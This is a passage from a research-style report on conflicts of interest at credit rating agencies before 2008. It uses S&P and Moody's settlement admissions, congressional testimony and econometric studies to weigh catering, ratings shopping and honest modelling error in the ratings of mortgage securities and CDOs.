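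S&P did not have to admit wrongdoing, as PBS noted, and Moody's (2017) stressed that its agreement contained no finding of any violation of law. No trial tested the evidence. But each firm's lawyers had good reason to keep damaging claims out of the statements, so the claims that remain are hard to dismiss. The government's summaries go further than the statements do. An official announcing the S&P settlement said the firm had let the pursuit of profits "bias its ratings", but S&P's admissions concern model updates, warnings and downgrades, and do not identify any bond that got a better grade than its analysts thought it deserved.

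### A model update that one bank disliked

CDO ratings mattered beyond the CDOs themselves because, as the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission explained, CDOs created a new source of demand for the lower-rated tranches of mortgage securities, which could otherwise be hard to sell. S&P rated CDOs with a model called CDO Evaluator. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Annex 1*, a statement of facts that S&P accepted, describes how S&P went about updating that model.

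In 2004, before his analysts had finished their analysis, the head of S&P's global CDO group set two goals for the new version. It should have little effect on non-investment-grade cash CDOs, which own actual bonds, so as not to hurt that business. It should also improve results for investment-grade deals by two or three notches, to win market share in synthetic CDOs, which take on the risk of bonds through derivative contracts. When a senior analyst proposed changes that threatened S&P's market share, the group head resisted them. In May 2004 he told staff to try out on customers a table of default assumptions he had drawn up. He later said this decision rested partly on business considerations. S&P did not adopt the table.

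S&P planned to release the new version, E3, after July 11, 2005, and sent information about it to several investment banks. On July 18 and 19, an S&P "client value manager" summarized one bank's response. For CDOs built from lower-rated assets, the existing model had given the "best" ratings of the three agencies, and S&P would lose that advantage with E3. S&P would gain nothing on high-quality assets either, because Moody's and Fitch could already do better than E3 there. On July 20, the managing director then in charge of the CDO group told the head of structured finance that the rollout was "toned down and slowed down" until S&P had dealt with these results.

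The bank only had to compare three models and tell S&P how it would rank after the change; it did not need to ask for a better grade on any particular deal. Economists model ratings shopping and ratings catering separately, but here S&P had a reason to cater to the bank because the bank was free to shop for ratings. The statement does not give the number of CDOs that S&P rated during the delay or estimate how E3 would have changed their grades.

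### A looser limit at Moody's

Moody's published a table of the expected loss it would tolerate at each grade. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Annex 1*, a statement Moody's accepted, cites a March 2004 internal memo warning that Moody's "may not be able to compete" in synthetic CDOs with its existing Aaa standard. Four weeks later, the committee in charge of structured finance criteria voted to use a looser limit for certain synthetic CDOs while a task force studied the table.

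The new limit was the geometric mean of the published limits for Aaa and Aa1, the next grade down. If those limits were $1 and $9 of expected loss per $100,000, the new limit would be √(1 × 9), or $3. A tranche with an expected loss of $2 would then fail the published test for Aaa but pass the one Moody's used.

The committee's minutes record two reasons for loosening the Aaa limit: it was far stricter than the history of corporate defaults seemed to justify, and it had "become a serious business issue". The first is a respectable argument for changing the limit, but not for hiding the change. The committee decided against a formal announcement, and Moody's put the looser limit into its publicly available rating software, where an outside user would not readily have noticed it.

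By 2005 Moody's had extended the practice to cash CDOs. In May 2006 the committee let each structured finance group choose between the published limit, the geometric mean and the arithmetic mean, which would be $5 in the example. Many arrangers knew about the looser limit, but Moody's never told the market as a whole. It returned to the published limit in November 2008, after its mass downgrades, and did not announce that change either.

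When Moody's removed the looser limit from its software in 2010, it announced that Aaa results had become about half a notch more conservative, which gives a rough measure of the limit's effect on grades. Many of the later downgrades spanned whole letter categories. The episode is strong evidence that commercial pressure changed a standard, but a change of that size cannot alone explain why so many Aaa bonds failed.

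Moody's mortgage ratings had a separate defect that may have been larger. The firm told investors that its ratings measured expected loss, but from 2001 its mortgage group used a tool that did not calculate expected loss for any tranche below Aaa. For a B2 rating, which is well into junk, the tool required only enough protection to cover the average loss forecast for the pool, although a B2 bond should survive losses somewhat above the average. A January 2007 memo acknowledged the error and advised staff not to mention it because the topic was "pretty sensitive". That October, a senior manager wrote that a colleague's first check had found the ratings "4 notches off".

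Nothing in Moody's admissions connects this tool to a client's request. Its designers meant it to reproduce the results of an older model that did calculate expected loss. It could have begun as a harmless shortcut, but when managers decided in October 2006 to look into it, one of their stated goals was to minimize any change in the protection that deals needed.

### S&P's warnings in 2007

An agency is supposed to keep checking a bond after first rating it, a job called surveillance. S&P's statement of facts includes an unusually complete record of what its surveillance staff knew as subprime mortgages began to fail.

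| Date | What happened at S&P |
|---|---|
| November 14, 2006 | The head of mortgage surveillance emails a spreadsheet named "Subprime_Trouble". In over half of the subprime deals S&P rated that year, severely overdue loans already equal at least a quarter of the protection for the lowest-rated class. |
| February 7, 2007 | Her staff recommend public warnings on tranches from about 30 deals, and a private watch on tranches from about 20 more. |
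| February 12 | A committee that includes staff from the group rating new deals approves public warnings on 18 tranches from 11 deals. |
| June 11 | Surveillance heads report that, for subprime tranches rated BBB or lower, severely overdue loans exceed the available protection on average. |
| June 27 | A senior analyst writes that losses on 2006 deals could pass 25 percent. The head of mortgage surveillance comments that AA and AAA bonds could then default. |
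| July 10–12 | S&P puts 612 classes of subprime bonds on public watch and two days later announces large-scale downgrades. |

For comparison, the AAA classes in the New Century deal had 20.65 percent subordination, plus whatever excess spread the loans produced.

The evidence about why S&P cut back the February warnings is mixed. The agenda for the February 7 meeting called for rating actions only after staff had discussed the effect on the structured finance business. Several colleagues said the head of mortgage surveillance regularly complained that executives stopped her from downgrading bonds because they feared losing business. But right after the February 12 decision, she wrote that she was "fine with where we are". Another manager gave a secondhand account that the head of structured finance, who worked outside the firm's analytical side, had decided on "incremental downgrades".

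From February 7 to July 10, S&P kept issuing and confirming ratings for CDOs backed largely by subprime RMBS, without adjusting its criteria for the downgrades its own analysts expected. Because CDO ratings relied on the ratings of the bonds they held, any delay in downgrading those bonds left the CDO ratings too high as well. The delay also made the eventual correction more abrupt. Senate investigators called the sudden mass downgrades "the immediate trigger for the financial crisis" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2011). That is a strong claim, because the mortgage losses would have emerged anyway.

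### How the pressure reached analysts

Moody's gave its managing directors targets for both market share and ratings quality, and left them to resolve any conflict between the two. A manager could see a lost deal within days, but a bad rating might take years to show up. In March 2004 a Moody's analyst who had consulted banks that issued CDOs warned senior managers that the firm would not get to rate "any synthetic transaction by them" unless it required about as little subordination as S&P did. His warning concerned the assumed correlation between corporate bonds, or how likely they are to default together. A higher assumed correlation makes an Aaa rating harder to reach.

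Moody's adopted new correlation assumptions, and in February 2005 its CDO managers noted that those for asset-backed securities had made the firm "more competitive", though it still required more protection than S&P. But when Moody's tested its proposed assumptions and models on four CDOs, only the two built from RMBS looked safer than before. Of the other two, one looked about the same and one looked riskier.

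Agencies could also try to take deals from one another. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Credit Rating Agencies and the Financial Crisis* (2009) includes a March 2007 email from Gus Harris, a managing director at Moody's. Harris had heard that Fitch was urging CDO managers to drop Moody's because Moody's demanded extra collateral when it doubted the value of the assets, and he wrote that Moody's had lost several deals over this. Stephen Joynt, Fitch's chief executive, replied that Fitch had a much smaller share of the subprime market than its rivals, and that close to a majority of its subprime ratings were third opinions that did not replace another agency's rating.

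Frank Raiter, who ran S&P's mortgage ratings until 2005, testified that managers routinely refused requests for more analysts and better data while sending as much profit as they could to S&P's parent, McGraw-Hill. His group had developed models based on 2.5 million and then 10 million loans, but S&P kept using one based on about 900,000. Deven Sharma, S&P's president, answered that analysts had tested the proposed replacement and found it less reliable, and that S&P had updated its model eight times since Raiter left. The hearing did not examine those test results, so it did not settle which model was more reliable.

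The volume of work left little time for each bond. Moody's gave 9,029 mortgage securities an Aaa rating in 2006, according to the commission's chairman in HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*. That is about 36 every working day, although one deal usually contained several securities.

Fear of being fired may also have influenced analysts. Froeba (2010), a former Moody's employee, told the commission that analysts once worried about being fired for getting an answer wrong, though they knew of nobody who had been. Later, he said, they began to hear of colleagues, and even whole groups, who had lost their jobs for describing risks accurately. His account was partly secondhand, and his main example came from a newspaper article, but such rumors can make analysts more cautious even if they are exaggerated.

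In *Testimony of Jerome S. Fons*, Fons (2008), a former Moody's managing director, put much of the blame on the combination of issuer-pays and rating shopping. He said the opacity of structured deals and the size of the fees let banks play the agencies off against one another, and arrangers typically chose the agency with the lowest standards. He also argued that issuer fees took thirty years to cause serious trouble because Moody's had changed. By his account, a 1994 magazine article about issuers' frustrations with the agencies prompted managers to make the firm friendlier to issuers, and after Moody's became a separate public company in 2000, stock options rewarded revenue growth.

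Fons had worked at Moody's for 17 years, but the committee he chaired dealt with companies, banks and governments, so he was not describing mortgage deals he had rated. Moody's 2000 spin-off also cannot explain the same behavior at S&P, which was still a division of McGraw-Hill. Fons did not want to return to the investor-pays model, because of free-riding. He thought the analysts he knew had high moral character, which fits his view that the business model kept them from putting investors first.

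### The agencies' defense

Raymond McDaniel, the chief executive of Moody's, made the usual point to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform that ratings are opinions. He also told it that a committee at Moody's votes on each rating so that none depends on a single analyst. Under S&P's code of conduct, an issuer's fee was to play no part in the analysis, and the firm reported that it had formally separated its commercial and analytical work from 2004.

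These safeguards protect the vote on a particular bond, but they do much less when business considerations have already affected the model or the limit that the committee applies, as happened with E3 and the geometric mean. Every member of a rating committee could vote honestly and still approve a lenient grade. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and State Partners Secure Nearly $864 Million Settlement With Moody's* lists commitments that address this problem. Moody's agreed to keep commercial staff from developing methodologies or deciding ratings, and to have a separate group review changes in method, though issuers would still choose the agency.

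The agencies also argued that almost nobody had foreseen such a severe fall in the housing market. Sharma said S&P's stress tests used data going back to the Great Depression. McDaniel said Moody's had warned about weaker lending since 2003 and raised its requirements. He said early figures on the 2006 loans had tracked those from the 2001 recession almost exactly, which delayed Moody's response by several months. This defense is reasonable for many ratings issued in 2005 and 2006, but much weaker for the CDOs that S&P rated in the spring of 2007, when its surveillance staff were already reporting rapid deterioration.

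Sharma's best statistical point was that S&P had upgraded about seven mortgage bonds for every one it downgraded between 1994 and 2006. If the original grades had been inflated, he argued, downgrades should have outnumbered upgrades. But house prices rose for most of that period, and a struggling borrower whose house has gained value can sell it or refinance, so even generously rated bonds would have done well. S&P also made the upgrades and downgrades itself, and Raiter testified that its surveillance staff did not run the rating model.

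Joynt asked the House committee to judge Fitch on its own conduct, not on other firms' emails. That is fair, since neither settlement involved Fitch and most of the published messages came from its two larger rivals. But his request leaves open what a similar search of Fitch's files would have found.

### Quotable messages and missing outcomes

Two exchanges from the House hearing show why it matters whether S&P went on to issue the rating. In March 2001 Raiter had to grade a mortgage bond that was going into a CDO called Pinstripe, and he asked for data on the individual loans. Richard Gugliada, an S&P managing director, called the request "totally unreasonable" and told him to produce an estimate anyway. The committee's chairman read this out as an example of lax practice, but Raiter said under questioning that he had refused and that his group never rated the bond. In April 2007 two other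 S&P employees discussed a deal that one of them thought S&P should not be rating. The other wrote that the model missed half the risk, and joked that S&P would rate a deal "structured by cows". The SEC told the committee that S&P did rate that deal, but the hearing did not establish what grade it gave or whether the model had missed half the risk.

Quotations can also be misattributed. During the hearing, the chairman corrected his opening statement, which had attributed a critical email to a Moody's vice chairman who had only forwarded an outsider's opinion. Members also quoted McDaniel as telling his board that Moody's struggled with a "dilemma" between winning business and keeping up quality. The settlement nine years later attributes nearly the same words to an unnamed managing director reflecting on corporate bonds. McDaniel may have presented a text that someone else drafted, and he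 did not disown it. Still, a passage about corporate bonds is weaker evidence about mortgage ratings than it seemed in 2008. It also dates from October 2007, so it reflects hindsight as well as what managers thought when they issued the ratings.

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations collected tens of millions of pages and conducted more than 150 interviews and depositions. The published documents are good evidence that managers sometimes put market share ahead of a stricter standard. They cannot establish how often that happened, because nobody chose the cases at random or compared them with the thousands of deals that left no embarrassing messages. Investigators looking for the causes of a disaster naturally publish messages that seem to reveal one, and they are less likely to publish an email in which an analyst turns down a banker's request.

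## What the ratings data show about mortgage securities before 2008

Economists have used data on thousands of securities to find out how often commercial pressure changed ratings and how much it mattered. Nobody knows what rating a bond would have received from an agency with nothing to gain, so they compare its actual rating with a benchmark, such as the output of the agency's own model or, most often, the bond's later performance. CDOs performed far worse than the RMBS they were built from.

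### Why CDOs did so much worse than RMBS

By April 2009, S&P had downgraded 42 percent, by value, of US housing-related securities issued from 2005 to 2007, according to its own figures, quoted in Hill's *Why Did Rating Agencies Do Such a Bad Job Rating Subprime Securities?* The share was 88 percent for CDOs made from asset-backed securities (bonds paid from pools of loans, including RMBS).

A bond that loses its AAA rating can still pay in full, and on average AAA subprime RMBS very nearly did. Ospina and Uhlig, in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, added up the losses through December 2013 on RMBS that had no backing from government-sponsored companies. A passage quoted in *The AAA tranche of subprime science, revisited* (2018) puts the loss at 0.42 percent of principal for AAA subprime bonds, compared with 2.2 percent for AAA bonds backed by prime mortgages.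 Across all grades, losses were less than $350 billion, or about 6.5 percent of the bonds' value before the crisis, according to the NBER's *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis*.

The common picture of worthless AAA subprime bonds is mostly wrong for RMBS. This doesn't fully vindicate the ratings, because Ospina and Uhlig accept that even 0.42 percent is a large loss for AAA bonds. The market they studied also dates back to 1987, and an average over so many years can hide heavier losses on bonds from 2006 and 2007.

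Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of residential mortgage-backed securities and $736 billion of collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) from 2000 to 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) reports that CDOs of asset-backed securities had cost financial institutions $218 billion in write-downs by February 2009, or 42 percent of all their write-downs in the crisis. Citigroup alone had lost $34 billion on them. Write-downs are accounting estimates and can later prove too high, but these were very large for the size of the CDO market.

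The CDOs that Benmelech and Dlugosz examined held about 150 securities each, but these were concentrated in a few asset types and years. On average, 70 percent of the assets were RMBS or bonds backed by home equity loans, and another 19 percent were tranches of other CDOs. About three-quarters came from 2005 and 2006.

This was dangerous because the slices were so thin. Imagine that a CDO has 25 percent subordination beneath its AAA tranche and owns 150 tranches like New Century's BBB class, each of which absorbs the losses on its own pool between 3.9 and 5.15 percent. If all the mortgage pools do equally badly, investors lose the following shares of their principal (ignoring excess spread):

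| Loss on every mortgage pool | AAA RMBS | BBB RMBS | AAA tranche of the CDO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9% | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| 4.5% | nothing | 48% | 31% |
| 5.15% | nothing | everything | everything |
| 20% | nothing | everything | everything |

The CDO's AAA tranche goes from safe to worthless over the same narrow range of losses as the BBB bonds, while the AAA RMBS can absorb another 15 points of losses. The same mistake about house prices, or the same leniency toward a client, could therefore do little harm to the AAA RMBS but wipe out the CDO's AAA tranche.

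### Did the biggest clients get better grades?

If agencies were catering, standards should have slipped as mortgage business grew, and slipped furthest for the clients who brought the most of it.

*MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom* (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery, 2010) found that rating standards for residential mortgage-backed securities deteriorated between 2005 and 2007, according to the summary in *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013). The 2010 study covered subprime bonds and Alt-A bonds, which are backed by loans of middling quality. Even among bonds with the same grade, simple, observable measures of risk in the mortgage pools helped predict which would default. These measures should have had no predictive power left if the agencies had made full use of them. This is good evidence of poor ratings, but it doesn't identify the cause. An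 overworked agency with an old model would leave the same information unused, and one that put too much weight on recent good years would also loosen its standards during a boom.

Comparisons between issuers are more informative about motive. In *Are All Ratings Created Equal?*, He, Qian and Strahan (2011) studied RMBS and similar bonds issued from 2000 to 2006, and classed issuers as large or small by their market share in the previous year. In 2000 the two groups' deals had almost the same proportion of AAA bonds, but by 2006 the proportion was clearly higher in large issuers' deals.

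That gap could have arisen without favoritism if large issuers had better loans, or it could understate the favoritism if they had worse ones. Because they could not observe everything about the loans, He and colleagues looked at the interest investors demanded. During the boom years of 2004 to 2006, investors demanded about 0.15 percentage points more on large issuers' bonds than on small issuers' bonds with the same grade. The average bond paid 1.47 points over its benchmark, so the difference was about 10 percent of that spread. Outside the boom there was no significant difference. By April 2009, prices of large issuers' boom-year bonds had fallen about 10 percent more than those of small issuers' bonds.

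This fits Bolton and colleagues' model, which predicts that agencies inflate ratings most in a boom and for important clients. However, when He and colleagues controlled for fixed differences between issuers, the price result held only for bonds rated below AAA. AAA bonds also turned out to have small losses, so their prices in April 2009 were a poor guide to what they would eventually pay.

Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured Debt Ratings*, better measured a client's importance by using the amount of business each issuer gave each agency. Bank of America, for example, gave S&P 76 percent more securitization business than it gave Fitch between 1999 and 2011. Differences like this let Efing and Hau control for an issuer's general reputation or skill, which should affect its ratings from every agency.

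They also measured the ratings of the whole deal, not just its AAA share. They replaced each tranche's grade with the average yield spread on bonds of that grade, then averaged those spreads across the deal, weighted by tranche size. A lower score means better ratings. For example, if AAA bonds typically pay 0.2 percentage points over the benchmark and BBB bonds pay 1.5, a deal that is 80 percent AAA and 20 percent BBB scores 0.46.

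A one-standard-deviation increase in shared business was associated with a score better by 41 percent of the average. If the deal in the example were average, that would be like raising its AAA share from 80 to about 95 percent. The effect appeared at all three agencies and was larger for complex deals and during the boom.

Of the 672 deals Efing and Hau studied, 620 were European and only 52 were North American, so the result provides little direct evidence about US subprime bonds. Causation might also run the other way. An issuer will naturally take more deals to an agency whose methods suit its loans, even if that agency favors no one. That would be shopping, while Efing and Hau interpret their result as catering.

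### AAA tranches larger than the model supported

A more direct test is to compare a rating with the agency's own calculations. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, did this for 916 CDOs, using data from S&P. They found that S&P often approved a larger AAA tranche than its main model supported, and that these upward adjustments grew over time. In a 2009 draft, they reported that 91.2 percent of the AAA notes met only S&P's standard for AA.

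The adjustments increased the AAA tranche most for CDOs where the model supported only a small one. Manager quality and excess spread did not explain the adjustments, although an agency may have good reasons to depart from a model, such as an unusually capable manager choosing the CDO's assets.

The CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades. This counts against the innocent explanation for raising low model results, which is that S&P's analysts were correcting the model's errors. An unusually low result is more likely than most to be too low, so a sensible analyst with other information about the deal would tend to raise it. If S&P's analysts had been doing that, the adjusted ratings should have held up about as well as the others.

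Griffin and Tang's test covers only S&P, and it measures leniency against a model whose own assumptions about mortgages were too optimistic. It also cannot show whether S&P made the adjustments because of competition, because that would require data on what its rivals would have approved.

### One rating or two

If arrangers shop among honest agencies, bonds with a single rating should do worse than others. Benmelech and Dlugosz tested this on 30,499 securities held in 534 CDOs. After allowing for the year of issue and type of security, they found that agencies were 6.1 percentage points more likely to downgrade a tranche with one rating than a tranche with three. Among downgraded tranches, those with a single rating fell 2.7 notches further. Tranches rated only by S&P did worst.

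The raw figures show the opposite pattern. Agencies had downgraded 12.8 percent of tranches with one rating, 16.2 percent of those with two and 21.8 percent of those with three. The year of issue probably accounts for much of the reversal, because 2006 and 2007 were the worst years and only about a quarter of the single-rated tranches came from them, compared with half of all rated tranches. The adjustment is therefore reasonable, but the conclusion depends on it. For AAA tranches alone, the estimated effect was 13.8 points in one version of the calculation and a statistically insignificant 7.7 in another.

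Griffin and colleagues found almost the reverse in CDOs. They measured, among other things, whether a CDO had an "event of default", meaning that it broke a condition in its prospectus, for instance by failing to pay interest in full. The odds of this were 0.28 times as high for a CDO rated only by Moody's or only by S&P as for one on which both agencies agreed. Adjusting for the yield that investors had demanded raised the ratio to 0.37. S&P's downgrades were also less severe for the CDOs it had rated alone, but Moody's downgrades showed no clear difference after the adjustment for yield.

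| | Benmelech and Dlugosz | Griffin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Securities | Bonds held inside 534 CDOs | AAA tranches issued by 2,790 CDOs |
| Years of issue | Mostly 2004 to 2007 | 1997 to 2007 |
| Outcome | Downgrades by January 2008 | Downgrades by June 2010, and events of default |
| Worse performance | One rating | Ratings from both Moody's and S&P |

Part of the disagreement comes from the dates. Moody's made 8,109 downgrades of structured securities in 2007 and 36,880 in the first nine months of 2008, so January 2008 was early in the collapse. The studies also followed different securities. Benmelech and Dlugosz looked at the bonds that CDO managers had bought, while Griffin and colleagues looked at the CDOs' own AAA tranches, many of which had nothing to do with mortgages. But Griffin and colleagues got the same result when they looked only at CDOs of asset-backed securities,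 so the mix of CDOs does not explain the disagreement.

The number of ratings a security received is a weak test for ratings shopping. Very few securities had only one, and an arranger could still have shopped a bond with two ratings to a third agency. Arrangers may also have worked hardest to get a second rating for their weakest deals, so a CDO with two AAA ratings could perform badly even if neither agency had loosened its standards.

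The better evidence comes from 716 CDOs for which Griffin and colleagues had both Moody's and S&P's assumptions. The agencies' estimates of the assets' default probability differed by an average of 30 percent, and their assumed correlations by 57 percent. When Griffin and colleagues put both sets of assumptions through the same model, the resulting AAA tranches differed in size by an average of 6 percent of the deal. Yet in the wider sample, when one agency rated a tranche AAA, the other nearly always did too.

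The agencies narrowed the gap between their models' results by adjusting them. When Moody's model supported an AAA tranche 10 percentage points larger than S&P's model did, S&P added about 7 points to its own figure. When S&P's model supported the larger tranche by the same margin, Moody's added about 3.5 points. An honest agency whose clients only shop around for ratings has no reason to adjust more when its competitor's model supports a larger AAA tranche.

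Larger adjustments predicted more severe downgrades. A one-standard-deviation increase in S&P's adjustment raised the odds of a more severe downgrade by S&P by 93 percent, and the equivalent increase for Moody's was 32 to 42 percent. Where S&P had originally considered the assets riskier than Moody's did, it later downgraded the CDO further than Moody's did, so the agencies seem to have returned to their original opinions.

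Competition does not explain why S&P also tended to approve a smaller AAA tranche than its model allowed when Moody's model was stricter. Griffin and colleagues suggest that arrangers often designed deals around Moody's model and so did not seek the largest AAA tranche that S&P would have allowed. Consistent with this, the final AAA tranches were closer in size to Moody's model results than to S&P's. But S&P might also have relied on information outside its model that brought it closer to Moody's view.

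Catering, then, explains CDO ratings better than shopping does, though the threat of shopping gave agencies a reason to cater. Eric Kolchinsky, who ran a CDO team at Moody's, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he managed to refuse only one especially questionable deal, and that the banker got two AAA ratings from other agencies. An agency that lost a deal this way would not need to lose many more before it relaxed its standard.

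There are also signs of ratings shopping. Until late 2005, S&P's model for CDOs of corporate debt assumed no correlation between companies in different industries, which made AAA ratings easier to get. When S&P revised its criteria that December, it put tranches from 18 deals on watch, 14 of which only S&P had rated. The balance between shopping and catering may have changed after the crisis. Owlett (2016), an undergraduate thesis, repeated part of the comparison on newer CDOs and found that those with two ratings had fewer downgrades.

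Investors protected themselves against shopping more than against catering. They could see when a CDO had only one rating, and they demanded about 0.05 percentage points more interest on its AAA tranches. He and colleagues found a similar penalty on RMBS below AAA. But Griffin and colleagues found no sign that yields reflected the agencies' adjustments to their models' results. Investors could not easily detect these adjustments.

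### The case for honest error

This evidence doesn't rule out a simpler explanation, that the agencies mostly believed their ratings and were wrong about how many mortgages would fail together. Coval, Jurek and Stafford showed in *The Economics of Structured Finance* (2009) that CDO valuations are reliable only if the analyst can be very confident about the inputs. The correlation between defaults is one of the most important inputs and one of the hardest to estimate.

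Suppose a CDO holds 100 bonds, each with a 5 percent chance of default, and its AAA tranche loses money only if more than 20 default. If defaults are independent, the chance of that is about one in 50 million. Now suppose there is a 90 percent chance of normal times, when each bond has a 1 percent chance of default, and a 10 percent chance of a national housing slump, when each has a 41 percent chance. Each bond still has a 5 percent chance of default overall. But a slump would almost certainly cause more than 20 defaults, so the AAA tranche now loses money about one time in ten.

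Benmelech and Dlugosz set out the mathematics behind this. If p is the probability of default, which varies with the state of the economy, the correlation between any two defaults is

(E[p²] − E[p]²) / (E[p] × (1 − E[p]))

where E means the average over possible states. In the example this is 0.0144 / 0.0475, or about 0.30. An analyst could grade every bond in the CDO correctly and still be disastrously wrong about the CDO itself by using 0 in place of 0.30. Evidence for the right figure was scarce, because subprime lending on a large scale was new and had never been through a nationwide fall in house prices.

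Many people with money at stake made the same mistake. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS arranged CDOs, and AIG, Ambac and MBIA insured them. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that these firms believed their own models and kept the risk of the supposedly safest tranches. They suffered some of the largest losses, which makes it hard to argue that they knew the grades were false, although an employee paid a yearly bonus may care less about a bond's risk than the bank's shareholders do.

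Hill, a law professor, gives the fullest argument that issuer fees alone do not explain the ratings. Issuers also pay for corporate ratings, yet only about 6 percent of investment-grade corporate debt had the top grade, AAA, in 2001, down from 25 percent in 1979. Hill argues that if AAA grades were for sale, more companies would have bought them. She also points out that investors in some kinds of deal insisted on a rating from S&P, which gave it little reason to yield to pressure from issuers.

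Hill argues that the agencies convinced themselves that clever structures could turn weak loans into large amounts of safe debt. Issuer fees gave them a motive to believe this and encouraged a "can do" attitude toward getting clients the grades they wanted. She thinks the fees may have been necessary for such bad ratings, but not sufficient.

The comparison with corporate ratings is weaker than it looks. As Hill herself notes, many companies did not want a AAA grade because they preferred to borrow more. They also could not redesign themselves to reach it, as an arranger can redesign a pool. The adjustments to CDO ratings are also hard to explain as sincere belief in the models, since the agencies were overriding the models.

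Hill's account of constant proportion debt obligations (CPDOs) shows how an issuer can benefit from an honest mistake by choosing the agency whose error favors it. CPDOs were complicated bets on the creditworthiness of companies, and Moody's and S&P rated them AAA in 2006. Moody's later discovered a programming error that may have raised its rating by up to four notches. Fitch's models had put the product barely above junk, but nobody had hired Fitch to rate it.

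Another test is how S&P treated its existing ratings after the market for new subprime bonds collapsed. *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (Lucas, 2023) reports that issuance fell from $509 billion in 2006 to $27 billion in the second half of 2007, and then to almost nothing. S&P could no longer win deals in this market by keeping old ratings high, and it badly needed to restore its reputation.

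S&P's ratings were still too high. In July 2008, analysts at the bank UBS identified 257 subprime bonds that they expected to lose all their principal, and all 257 eventually did. S&P still rated 39 of them investment grade at the time. Lucas concludes that S&P's analysts lacked skill. He thinks their ability had declined because the issuer-pays arrangement and the rules that relied on ratings had let S&P make money for decades without being good at credit analysis. If he is right, a new payment system would not by itself produce accurate ratings.

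Lucas judges S&P partly against forecasts from his own research at UBS, though those forecasts came true. S&P may still have had an incentive to keep its ratings high after new business stopped. It still rated other securities for some of the same banks, and a quick downgrade would have meant admitting that the original grade was wrong when investors were looking for someone to sue. The episode is good evidence that S&P was slow and inaccurate during this period, but weaker evidence of why it had originally given the bonds high grades.

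### How much the conflict can explain

The studies of large and favored clients measure differences between issuers, so they don't capture leniency that every issuer received. If competition led an agency to loosen its standard for all CDOs, comparing its large and small clients would not reveal the change. In that respect, the studies understate the effect of the conflict of interest.

However, small issuers' bonds collapsed too. The result from He and colleagues implies that if a small issuer's bond lost $50 of its price, a similar bond from a large issuer lost about $55. Favoritism toward large issuers can explain the extra $5, but the other $50 needs a cause that applies to both, such as falling house prices, market panic, models that underestimated correlation, or a general loosening of standards.

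AAA subprime RMBS had little lasting failure for the issuer-pays conflict of interest to explain. Most of the damage to RMBS investors was in the thin lower tranches, where an agency that lowered the required subordination by a percentage point or two to please a client could cause a bond to fail that would otherwise have survived. The studies do not show how many bonds were close enough to failing for that difference to matter.

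The evidence that agencies catered to issuers is strongest for CDOs, but honest modeling error also did the most damage there. Suppose a model supports a 70 percent AAA tranche and the agency adjusts this to 80 percent to match a competitor. If the CDO's assets lose 25 percent of their value, the AAA investors lose 6 percent, whereas they would have lost nothing without the adjustment. If the assets lose 80 percent, the AAA investors lose 75 percent with the adjustment and 71 percent without it. Many mortgage CDOs were closer to the second case, so stricter use of the same models would not have prevented large losses on their AAA tranches.

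Stricter ratings might have prevented some CDOs from being created. A smaller AAA tranche would have provided less cheap funding, making many deals less profitable or not worth doing. With fewer CDOs to buy the lower tranches of RMBS, lenders would have found it harder to finance the worst mortgages. The conflict of interest could therefore have done more harm by increasing the number of deals than by distorting any one rating, but these studies can't test that because they compare only completed deals.

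## What happened when the payer or the chooser changed

Issuers paid for the ratings on nearly all mortgage bonds before 2008, so studies of those bonds cannot show how an agency paid by someone else would have rated them. Researchers could make that comparison with corporate bonds, because S&P began charging issuers four years after Moody's did and later faced two very different competitors. The best evidence on changing both the payer and the chooser comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in India.

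### One bond, two paymasters

Moody's started charging issuers in 1970, while S&P charged investors until July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued from 1971 to 1978. When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P started charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

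Using Moody's as a benchmark rules out many other explanations. If a stronger economy had made companies safer, both agencies should have raised their grades, leaving the gap between them unchanged. Some other change inside S&P in 1974 could still have closed the gap. But in the published version of the study, Jiang and colleagues (2012) report that S&P's grades rose only for bonds that were likely to bring higher fees or had weaker credit, and a general change in method would not obviously favor bonds with higher fees.

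Ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. The increase lowered the interest rate by roughly 0.10 percentage points, which saved the issuer $51,000 a year on a bond of about $51 million.

Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, argues that these bonds deserved their higher grades, so the grades were not inflated. A company is more likely to show private information to an agency it has a contract with, so an issuer-paid agency may know more. Bonsall found that more optimistic issuer-paid ratings predicted higher future profits. After the switch, issuer-paid agencies' predictions of default also became more accurate and timely relative to those of investor-paid agencies.

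A company would mostly volunteer private information that was good news, so the average grade could rise without any favoritism. A company with weak credit also has more to gain from sharing such information, which could explain part of the pattern that Jiang and colleagues attribute to issuers' bargaining power. Private information is a poorer explanation of why grades rose for bonds with higher fees. Bonsall's default results test more directly whether the grades were deserved, but they probably rest on few cases because few rated companies default.

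A new payer may also change what information other kinds of evaluators get to see. An inspector hired by a factory may be both more lenient and better informed. Determining which effect is larger requires comparing the grades with later outcomes. The size of the effect generalizes less well, because these were simple corporate bonds, not deals that an arranger could redesign to reach a threshold.

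### A rater the issuer did not hire

The Egan-Jones Rating Company sells its ratings to investors. It began covering companies that S&P already rated, at different dates for different companies. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?*, compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones arrived. Afterward, S&P's ratings responded more to changes in credit risk, and its rating changes contained more information. S&P's grades also moved down, and markets reacted more strongly when it changed them, according to a review of the research by Bae, Driss and Roberts (2017), *Do Credit Rating Agencies Inflate Their Ratings?*

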